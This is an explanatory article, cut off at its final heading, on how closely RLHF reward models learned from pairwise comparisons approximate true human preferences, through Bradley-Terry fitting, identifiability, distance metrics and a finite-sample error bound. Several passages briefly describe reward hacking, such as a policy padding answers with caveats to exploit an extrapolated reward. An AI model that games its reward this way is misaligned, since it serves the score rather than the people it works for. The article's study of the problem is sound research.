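# How close a learned reward model comes to true human preferences: error bounds and the error finite data leaves

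## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Chatbot developers train it on human judgments, usually comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train the chatbot so that its responses score highly. Because the score is used in place of a human judgment, this training can cover far more responses than anyone could read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

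Comparisons suit the purpose because it is often much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as politeness or safety rarely come down to a single correct response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make both points in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. But nobody can directly observe the preferences behind the choices, so theorists posit a "true reward", an unseen function that generates people's choices, and ask how far the learned score lies from it.

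OpenAI set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned a language model to imitate them. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used these rankings to train the reward model. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on another 31,000 prompts to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Datasets are now much larger. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated through human checking and automated judging. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), current pipelines also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and some merge several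 specialist models at the end. Preference-based reward models remain the usual tool where no such check exists.

### From one comparison to a training loss

Liu and colleagues work through a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A person asked a chatbot whether it knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, but added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

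What enters training is a triple: the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. It contains no reason for the choice and no measure of how strongly the person felt. To get from such triples to a score, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference in reward:

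P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that a person perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, then the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution, which gives the formula. There are good reasons to doubt that real people choose this way.

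Human comparisons contain some noise. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. If every pair had the same reward difference and the labelers chose independently under Bradley-Terry, each would have picked the better response about 84 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of roughly 1.6. Reward differences vary across actual pairs, but the estimate gives a sense of how uncertain a single choice is.

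The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the person made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose that the reward model currently scores the Ramaphosa answer at 2 and the Zuma answer at 1. It then assigns the observed choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training changes the parameters to bring the average loss down. Over n comparisons, this is the same as maximising the log-likelihood

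ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ log σ(r_θ(xᵢ, y_w,ᵢ) − r_θ(xᵢ, y_l,ᵢ)),

where θ stands for the reward model's parameters. The value that maximises it, under which the observed choices are most probable, is the maximum likelihood estimate, written θ̂.

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. InstructGPT's rankings had 4 to 9 responses, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, and 33,000 prompts yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million. Pairs from the same ranking share responses, so their information overlaps, and the number of comparisons, n, overstates the amount of independent data. OpenAI reports in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that when it shuffled all the pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. OpenAI instead processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

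### The fit as a logistic regression

A reward model usually begins as a language model. Inside it, a transformer network converts the text into lists of numbers, and a last layer uses them to predict the next word or word fragment. Developers remove that last layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number. Write φ(x, y) for the list of numbers, or feature vector, that the network produces at the end of the prompt and response. The score is then a weighted sum of the features:

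r_θ(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y)

If the features stay fixed and only the weights θ change, the difference in reward between the two responses is θ·z, where z = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l) is the difference between their feature vectors. The probability of the observed choice is σ(θ·z). This is logistic regression without an intercept, with feature differences as the explanatory variables, so we can use the existing statistical theory of regression to study its error.

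For a single comparison, the gradient of the log-likelihood is (1 − σ(θ·z)) z. Each step therefore moves the weights along z, and moves them further when the reward model gave the observed choice a lower probability. The gradient is 0.27 z when the model already scores the Ramaphosa answer 1 higher than the Zuma answer, and 0.73 z when it scores the Zuma answer 1 higher. If two responses do not differ on a feature, that feature's entry in z is zero and the comparison does not change its weight.

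The number of weights, d, is the length of the feature vector. Liu and colleagues list it for several older models: 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3. These numbers are small compared with the number of available comparisons, but they count only the last layer's weights, and in practice developers train the whole network. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* range from 0.6 to 8 billion.

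Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, keep the features φ(x, y) fixed to make the analysis tractable, and acknowledge that InstructGPT did not. They assume that the true reward equals θ*·φ(x, y) for some parameter θ*, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with that reward. Under these assumptions, how close the reward model comes to true preferences depends on the gap between the learned vector θ̂ and θ*. But θ* exists only if the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, a condition statisticians call realizability.

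### From the learned reward to a policy

A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses a response to a prompt. For a language model, it is a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses. The standard setting has one step: a prompt arrives, the policy produces a complete response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Policy training looks for the π that maximises

(average learned reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

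The second term is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which penalizes the new policy π for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

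The penalty has been used since this method was first applied to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) uses it to keep the policy from moving too far from the original model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) adds a reason that bears directly on reward error. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text used to train the reward model.

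The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state as

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the reference policy is equally likely to give the Ramaphosa and the Zuma answers, and that the learned reward favours the former by 1. With β = 1, the trained policy prefers Ramaphosa by odds of 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Errors grow in the same way. A mistake of 0.5 in the reward difference multiplies the odds by 1.6 in the one case and by 148 in the other, so no single size of reward error counts as small for every policy.

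Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, uses the policy's own probabilities to define a reward and fits it to the same comparisons with the same likelihood, so the statistical problem is largely unchanged.

The usual measure of the final damage is regret, which is how much true reward a policy loses against the best policy. For a policy π̂ trained on the learned reward, Zhu and colleagues define it as

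regret(π̂) = average over prompts of [r*(x, π*(x)) − r*(x, π̂(x))],

where r* is the true reward and π* always picks the response with the highest true reward. Regret and reward error can come apart. A reward model that doubled every true score would be badly wrong as a measurement, yet its favourite responses would be the right ones and its regret would be zero.

### Four questions in one

Asking how far a reward model is from the truth combines several questions. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists separately whether a learning method converges to a good reward, how much data it needs, how much worse it does when its assumptions about people are wrong, and how best to optimise a reward whose error has a known limit. Four questions matter for a reward model trained on comparisons, and the chatbot's answer about South Africa can illustrate each.

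The comparisons may not single out one reward. In the example, the preferred answer was both the correct one and the longer one. If this were true of every comparison, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length would explain the choices equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this ambiguity in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* and note that it is harmless when all the candidate rewards lead to the same outcome. One harmless ambiguity is always present, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the choice probabilities nor the ranking of the responses.

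Estimation error is the part of the gap between a learned reward model and true human preferences that comes from having finitely many comparisons. Suppose some comparisons set a short correct answer against a long wrong one. Fifty of them would give a rough idea of how people weigh accuracy against length, and fifty thousand would give a far more precise one.

Misspecification error is the error that remains, however much data there is, because the model of human choice is wrong. For example, half of the annotators may value GPT-4's reminder to check the latest sources, while the other half find it tiresome. A single reward fitted to their pooled choices will treat the reminder as worth almost nothing, which is wrong for all of them, and more data will only make that estimate more precise.

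A reward model that predicts annotators' choices between short answers well may still be inaccurate on the answers a policy learns to produce. If the learned score rises a little with every caveat, for example, policy training may end with answers that add a page of caveats to a single name. No annotator ever judged such an answer, so its score is an extrapolation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small worked example of this kind, in which the reward looks predictive in training but optimising it lowers the rate of acceptable outputs.

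Zhu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the features and weights have limited size, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, then θ̂ probably lies within a computable distance of θ*, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This bound covers only sampling error, not error from a wrong model of human choice, and its measure of distance discounts whatever the comparisons never tested. It also doesn't guarantee that a policy based on the fitted reward will perform well. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons went into the fit.

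## Which true reward, and which distance to it

The distance between θ̂ and θ* is clear only once we decide which rewards count as the same and what kind of difference to measure. Many reward functions predict exactly the same human choices, but only some of them lead to the same policy, and others lead to opposite ones. Two different rewards can also be far apart by one measure and have zero distance by another.

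### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Adding a constant c(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x doesn't change any predicted choice, and the constant can differ between prompts. A reward model could add 100 points to every answer to a prompt about South Africa, and nothing to answers to prompts about Brazil, and fit the data equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that the shift doesn't change the policy trained under a KL penalty either. It multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and the normalizing constant Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

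The shift does cause trouble when developers combine raw scores. Some train several reward models and use the lowest score for each response, to guard against one model's mistakes. Suppose one model scores the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers at 2 and 1, while another scores them at 11 and 12. The lowest score for each answer comes from the first model, so the second model's opposite ranking has no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Helping or Herding?* and address it with a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

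The scale of the reward depends on an assumption about noise. A more general model gives the chance of preferring y₁ as σ([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/τ), where the temperature τ describes how erratically people choose. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) notes that multiplying all rewards and τ by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons determine only the ratio of reward to noise. Standard reward models set τ = 1. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a pair that annotators label correctly 90 percent of the time. Doubling the temperature lowers this to 75 percent, as would halving the difference in quality. Careless annotators therefore produce a reward model with smaller score differences than careful annotators with the same values. The highest-scoring response stays the same, but a policy trained with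 a KL penalty changes, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects more generally to inferring the strength of a preference from how often people express it. Suppose that 99 percent of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and 99 percent prefer an answer without a dangerous medical error. The Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements a reward difference of 4.6. That would be right only if people's judgments were equally noisy in both cases, but spelling mistakes may be easy to spot. Real datasets also rarely compare the same pair more than once, so the frequencies are extrapolated from similar pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds that, without further assumptions, the data cannot separate what people value from what they notice or do by default. For example, if annotators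 pick concise answers out of habit, a reward for conciseness can fit their choices perfectly.

Comparisons also leave a free constant between groups of responses that annotators never compare with each other. If annotators compare answer A with B and C with D, but never across the pairs, adding 10 to the rewards of C and D doesn't change the predicted choice within either pair. It may still change which of the four answers ranks first. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states the general requirement that comparisons must link all the items into one connected network before a global ranking is possible. The shift between prompts has the same cause, since annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. That shift is harmless because a policy never has to choose between answers to different prompts.

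With finite data, a few comparisons between two groups of responses identify the constant offset between their rewards in principle but estimate it poorly. If one group wins every such comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the offset grows, and no finite estimate maximises it. A reward model can link groups that annotators never compared because its features apply to all responses, but *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that the model's scores are meaningfully comparable only for responses or features that similar training comparisons connect.

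In the linear model, these gaps are directions in feature space. If a nonzero vector v satisfies v·z = 0 for every feature difference z in the data, then θ and θ + v predict the same choices for those comparisons. Such a v exists unless the feature differences span the whole space.

For example, suppose that responses have two features, accuracy and brevity, and that people value them equally, so θ* = (1, 1). In every comparison, one response is more accurate by one unit and both are equally brief, so z is always (1, 0). The learned parameters θ̂ = (1, −1) give θ·z = 1, as θ* does, and both predict that people will choose the more accurate response 73 percent of the time. More comparisons of this kind cannot distinguish them, and the second weight keeps its initial value. But when two responses are equally accurate, the learned reward is higher for the longer one, although people prefer the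 briefer one.

Eisenstein and colleagues observed a similar effect in practice. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human comparisons of summaries. At the 3-billion-parameter size, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretrainings each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different summaries more than half the time. Some of these summaries were probably similar in quality, but reward models from other pretrainings also gave the chosen summaries significantly lower scores than the model that had picked them.

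### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Skalse and colleagues work out how much ambiguity would remain with unlimited data. They study tasks with many steps, in which annotators compare trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, by their total reward. They assume that the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known noise level and judge every possible pair often enough to reveal its exact choice probability. Because the logistic function maps each reward difference to a different probability, these probabilities determine the exact difference in total reward between any two trajectories.

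If people compare fragments of any length, including empty fragments with a total reward of zero, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete trajectories, an ambiguity called potential shaping remains. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where the discount factor γ is the weight of the next step relative to the current one. The amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, so only the starting state's Φ affects the total. If Φ is the same for all starting states, every total changes by the same amount and no choice changes.

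Annotators who never make mistakes reveal less about the true reward than annotators whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they always pick the trajectory with the higher total reward, their choices show the order of the totals but not the distances between them. Suppose three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 2.5 under one reward and 1, 2 and 100 under another. A perfectly consistent person would rank them the same way under both. But getting the middle outcome for certain is better than a coin toss between the other two under the first reward, and worse under the second. Noiseless comparisons therefore may not be enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain outcomes. Noisy comparisons avoid this problem only because, under Bradley-Terry, the error rate depends on the size of the difference. An annotator who made mistakes on 10 percent of all pairs, no matter how easy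 the pair, would reveal nothing beyond the order.

Neither potential shaping nor multiplying the reward by a positive number changes how a reward ranks policies. So with unlimited noisy comparisons, the remaining ambiguity does not affect which policy is best in the environment where people made the comparisons. It can cause errors if the environment changes, because the data do not constrain the rewards of steps that were unreachable during training, and a new environment may make those steps possible.

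Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between trajectories with different starting states, which leaves only one constant undetermined, but chatbot annotators compare answers to a single prompt, so each prompt can have its own undetermined constant. More importantly, annotators can't compare every possible pair of texts, and the reward can be wrong along directions the comparisons didn't test, in ways that change the policy.

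In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025; published at ICLR 2026), Lazzati and Metelli measure how much loss such ambiguity could cause. They call the set of all rewards that fit the feedback the feasible set. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss over the set, and call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task.

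In the example with accuracy and brevity, suppose the weight on brevity is known to lie between −1 and 1, and the task is to estimate the reward difference between two responses that differ by one unit of brevity. The learned reward gives −1, which is wrong by 2 if the true weight is 1. An estimate of 0 cannot be wrong by more than 1, so the uninformativeness is 1. For two responses that differ only in accuracy, every reward in the feasible set gives the same difference, so the uninformativeness is 0. The same data can therefore be enough for one task but not for another. Lazzati and Metelli provide an efficient algorithm for one family of tasks, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. The guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward, which it may not if the model of human choice is wrong.

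### Different network parameters, same reward

Neural networks add a further ambiguity that no data could remove, because different parameters can compute the same reward for every possible input. Consider a tiny network with one input u and two hidden units. The units are of the ReLU type, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

r(u) = a₁ max(0, w₁u) + a₂ max(0, w₂u)

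Let the parameters (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂) be (1, 2, 3, −1). Swapping the two units gives (3, −1, 1, 2), which computes exactly the same function but is a Euclidean distance of 5.1 away. Multiplying the original w₁ by 10 and dividing a₁ by 10 also leaves the function unchanged but moves the parameters by 9.2, and larger factors can move them arbitrarily far.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts these symmetries for a layer with d₁ hidden units. The units can be ordered in d₁! ways, or about 3.6 million for ten units, and each unit has its own free scaling factor. Reordering the units leaves the network's output unchanged whatever the activation function, but rescaling them does not when the activation is, for example, sigmoid or tanh. ReLU networks can also have other symmetries, according to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter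 Spaces* (2025).

So even if a network can represent the true reward perfectly, there is no single θ* for θ̂ to approach. One can measure the distance to the nearest equivalent parameter vector, or compare the reward functions directly. The free scaling factors also give the data covariance of a ReLU network at least one zero eigenvalue, which is a problem for any error bound that assumes all its eigenvalues are positive.

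### Measuring the gap

For a linear reward with known features, the network symmetries disappear, and the parameter error Δ = θ̂ − θ* is a natural starting point. Its Euclidean length, √(Δ₁² + … + Δ_d²), counts errors on all features equally, whether or not the data or the policy ever involve them. It also depends on units. If a feature records text length in thousands of words instead of words, its weight and the error in that weight become a thousand times larger.

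The data semi-norm weights the error by the data covariance:

‖Δ‖_Σ_D = √(Δᵀ Σ_D Δ), where Σ_D = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ

Multiplying this out gives √[(1/n) Σᵢ (Δ·zᵢ)²], the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference over the compared pairs. It is a semi-norm because it can be zero even when Δ is not. Zhu and colleagues use this distance for their bound. It suits the data well because the comparisons provide evidence about these differences.

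One can also compare predicted choice probabilities by averaging |σ(θ̂·z) − σ(θ*·z)| over a set of pairs. The slope of the logistic function is never above 1/4, so an error in the reward difference causes a probability error at most a quarter as large. But a large reward error may change the probability only slightly. If the true difference is 5 and the learned one is 8, the predicted probability moves only from 99.3 to 99.97 percent. The error in the reward difference is at most the probability error divided by the curvature constant γ, which is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range of reward differences.

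The share of misordered pairs is the fraction of pairs for which θ̂·z and θ*·z have opposite signs. It ignores scale, and a mistake about two nearly equal responses counts as much as a mistake about a harmful response. Developers usually report a different error rate, which counts disagreements with human labels that are noisy enough that even the true reward would disagree with some of them.

Regret depends on which responses the policy can choose from and how strongly it favours high scores, so the same reward model can have low regret in one use and high regret in another.

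In the example with θ* = (1, 1) and θ̂ = (1, −1), the parameter error is Δ = (0, −2) and the Euclidean distance is 2. The data vary only in the first feature, so Σ_D has a 1 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the semi-norm distance is 0. The other measures depend on which pair of responses one looks at:

| Measure | Pair differing by 1 in accuracy | Pair differing by 1 in brevity |
|---|---|---|
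| Error in reward difference | 0 | 2 |
| Error in choice probability | 0 | 0.46 |
| Order of the two responses | Correct | Reversed |
| Regret from picking the higher score | 0 | 1 |

Now suppose training had produced (2, 2) instead. Its semi-norm distance from θ* is 1, and its choice probabilities on the training pairs are off by 0.15. It is worse by both measures than (1, −1), which fits perfectly. But it orders every pair of responses correctly, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring response has no regret.

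### Distances that ignore harmless differences

An ordinary distance between reward functions can be large when the difference is harmless, as with (2, 2). Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that it can also be tiny when the difference matters. For example, a reward near zero everywhere is very close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in reverse. Several researchers have therefore designed distances that remove harmless differences before measuring the rest.

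*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC puts both rewards into a standard form that removes potential shaping, then computes their correlation ρ over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have distance 0, and exact opposites have distance 1. In the two-feature example, if accuracy and brevity vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation step alone puts (2, 2) at distance 0 from θ* and (1, −1) at distance 0.71. If only accuracy varies, (1, −1) is also at distance 0. EPIC therefore removes the effect of scale, but the distance still depends on which steps the distribution covers.

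Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the policy that is best for the learned reward is at most

16K × ‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − discount factor),

where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward. The constant K is large if the best policies for the two rewards often take steps that are rare in the chosen distribution. With a uniform distribution, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. That is 100,000 for a small problem with 100 states and 10 actions, so the bound says little unless the EPIC distance is tiny.

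STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics also take account of how the environment responds to actions. If an action can lead to several next states, only the average reward over those states affects the distance. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, with regret measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC has no such guarantee, because ‖R‖₂ can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem because its distance is defined for one particular environment.

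In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, and a comparable STARC metric had 0.86. Estimating STARC distances by sampling is less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, two rewards that differed only by potential shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for a reward and its exact negative was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the two pairs correctly.

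Measuring either distance requires knowing the true reward, which is possible in a benchmark but not with human preferences. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a carefully built substitute. By the triangle inequality, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's distance from the true reward. That second distance has to be bounded in some other way.

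## The error bound for a linear reward model

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound in the data semi-norm that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but its constant factor can be very large.

### One pair compared many times

Suppose that n people independently compare the same two responses, and the better one wins w times. The maximum likelihood estimate of the reward difference is log(w/(n − w)), the logarithm of the observed odds. If the true difference is 1, the better response wins 73 percent of the time on average, and 73 wins out of 100 give an estimate of 0.99. The standard error, or typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is approximately

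1/√(n p(1 − p)),

where p is the true chance that the better response wins. Here p(1 − p) is 0.197, so the standard error is 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.023 after 10,000. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data.

The quantity p(1 − p) is also the slope of the logistic function at the true reward difference, so the estimate is least precise where the function is nearly flat.

With a true difference of 5, the better response wins 99.3 percent of the time. In 100 comparisons, there is about a 50 percent chance that the worse response never wins, which makes the estimate infinite. If it wins once, the estimate is 4.6, and if it wins twice, the estimate is 3.9, so no possible outcome gives an estimate close to 5. Even after 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.12, more than five times the 0.023 for a difference of 1. Reducing it to 0.023 would take about 300,000 comparisons.

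The same thing can happen with many features. No finite estimate exists if some nonzero θ satisfies θ·zᵢ ≥ 0 for every comparison, provided that the feature differences span the whole space (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024, *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*). Such a θ never contradicts a human choice. It is more likely to exist when there are more features, because there are more ways to fit the choices, and when people's preferences are clearer, because θ* itself then contradicts few choices. If people chose by tossing coins, such a θ would almost always exist with fewer than about 2d comparisons, or 8,192 for 4,096 features. The threshold is higher for real preferences.

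Theorists avoid infinite estimates by assuming a limit on the rewards. If the difference in reward cannot exceed 6, 100 straight wins give an estimate of 6, which is wrong by only 1. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) shows that without such a limit the worst-case error of any method is infinite, because no method can reliably estimate arbitrarily small probabilities from a fixed number of choices. The limit also gives the logistic function a minimum slope, the curvature constant γ.

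### What the bound states

Zhu and colleagues assume that every feature vector φ(x, y) has Euclidean length at most L and that θ* has length at most B. They also restrict the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ to vectors of length at most B. Their Lemma 3.1 states that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C √[ (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ].

The left side of the bound is the data semi-norm with a small addition. I is the identity matrix, so the square of this distance is the squared data semi-norm plus λ times the squared Euclidean length of the error. The added term gives every direction some weight, including directions that the comparisons did not cover. The person applying the bound chooses λ, which is a setting in the analysis rather than a property of the data or the reward model.

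On the right side of the bound, n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of weights. The bound may fail with probability δ. Choosing a smaller δ loosens the bound only slightly when there are 4,096 weights, because the logarithm is about 3 for δ = 0.05 and about 14 for δ of one in a million, both small compared with 4,096. C is a constant that does not depend on the other quantities, and the lemma does not give its value.

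The bound treats the compared pairs as given, so the probability refers only to the randomness in people's choices. It also requires these choices to be independent, which they are not when developers split rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for this procedure if n counts rankings instead of pairs, which makes n about 33,000 for InstructGPT.

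Fitting the likelihood of each complete ranking, without splitting it, gives a worse guarantee. For rankings of K responses, the first term under the square root grows by a factor of K⁴, which is 256 for four responses and 6,561 for nine. Zhu and colleagues think this factor comes from a loose proof. In large samples, fitting complete rankings is more precise than splitting them.

### Where the bound comes from

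The proof uses the curvature and slope at θ* of the training loss f(θ), averaged over the n comparisons. If f curves upwards sharply around θ*, parameters far from θ* fit the data noticeably worse. If the gradient g of f at θ* is small, noise in people's choices can't have moved the minimum very far. Δ denotes the error θ̂ − θ*.

**Curvature.** The second derivative of −log σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), the slope of the logistic function. The second derivative of f in a direction v is therefore

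(1/n) Σᵢ σ(θ·zᵢ)(1 − σ(θ·zᵢ)) (v·zᵢ)².

Each slope is at least γ, so the whole expression is at least γ(1/n) Σᵢ (v·zᵢ)², which is γ times the squared data semi-norm of v. This is how Σ_D enters the bound: the loss curves only in directions in which the compared responses differ. Both θ* and θ̂ have length at most B, and so does every point on the line between them. Taylor's theorem then gives

f(θ̂) ≥ f(θ*) + g·Δ + (γ/2) ‖Δ‖²_Σ_D.

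Zhu and colleagues leave out the factor of 1/2, which changes only C.

**Gradient.** For each comparison, fix an order of the two responses before anyone chooses. Let u be the first response's features minus the second's, and let p be the true chance that the first one wins. If it wins, the comparison contributes −(1 − p)u/n to g. If it loses, the comparison contributes pu/n. The average contribution is

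p × [−(1 − p)u/n] + (1 − p) × [pu/n] = 0.

With p = 0.73, for instance, a push of 0.27 in one direction happens 73 percent of the time, and a push of 0.73 in the other direction happens 27 percent of the time. The pushes cancel on average, leaving only noise.

The proof measures this noise by ‖g‖* = √(gᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹g), which counts noise less in directions where the data vary a lot. If s₁, …, s_d are the eigenvalues of Σ_D, then the average of ‖g‖*² is at most

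(1/4n) Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ) ≤ d/(4n).

The 1/4 is the largest possible value of p(1 − p). Each of the d directions adds at most 1/(4n) to the average of ‖g‖*², so the bound grows with d. A standard inequality for sums of independent random terms then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ‖g‖*² is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n.

**Combination.** Because θ̂ minimises the loss, f(θ̂) ≤ f(θ*). Putting this into the Taylor inequality gives

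(γ/2) ‖Δ‖²_Σ_D ≤ −g·Δ ≤ ‖g‖* × ‖Δ‖_(Σ_D + λI),

where the last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If Σ_D is invertible, λ can be zero. The two distances are then the same, and dividing by the distance leaves ‖Δ‖_Σ_D ≤ (2/γ)‖g‖*. Inserting the limit on ‖g‖* gives the first term of the lemma.

If Σ_D is not invertible, the distance on the right includes an extra λ‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the error. Two vectors of length at most B are at most 2B apart, so this extra amount is at most 4λB². Solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives

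‖Δ‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ (2/γ)‖g‖* + 2B√λ,

which is the lemma up to the constant. The term λB² is thus an allowance for untested directions, in which only the assumed limit B restrains the error.

The bound depends on the contributions to g cancelling, which happens only if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with reward θ*·φ. If they don't, g can keep a nonzero average that more data will not remove. Imperfect training matters less. Zhu and colleagues note that if the loss at θ̂ is slightly above the minimum, the same argument works with that excess added.

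### The exponent in γ

The lemma as printed defines γ as 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)). This is the slope of the logistic function at LB, so it assumes that no reward difference exceeds LB. But L bounds the length of each feature vector, so the difference between two vectors can have length 2L, and the reward difference can reach 2LB. The proof in the appendix uses 2LB, and so does Theorem 4.2 of the same paper, which covers rankings split into pairs and includes single comparisons as a special case. The LB in the lemma looks like a slip, though it would be correct if L bounded the length of the feature differences instead.

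The slip is easy to make and has large consequences, because γ falls roughly exponentially with the largest reward difference. It is 0.197 for a difference of 1, 0.105 for 2, 0.0066 for 5 and 0.000045 for 10. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that all earlier guarantees for methods that gather comparisons during training had this exponential dependence. They also see it as a practical problem, since a question with one correct answer can easily produce nearly unanimous choices. Their algorithm avoids the dependence by comparing new responses with those of a recent, already improved policy, so that neither response is strongly preferred. Their guarantee covers finding a good policy, but not estimating every reward difference accurately.

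### How many comparisons the bound asks for

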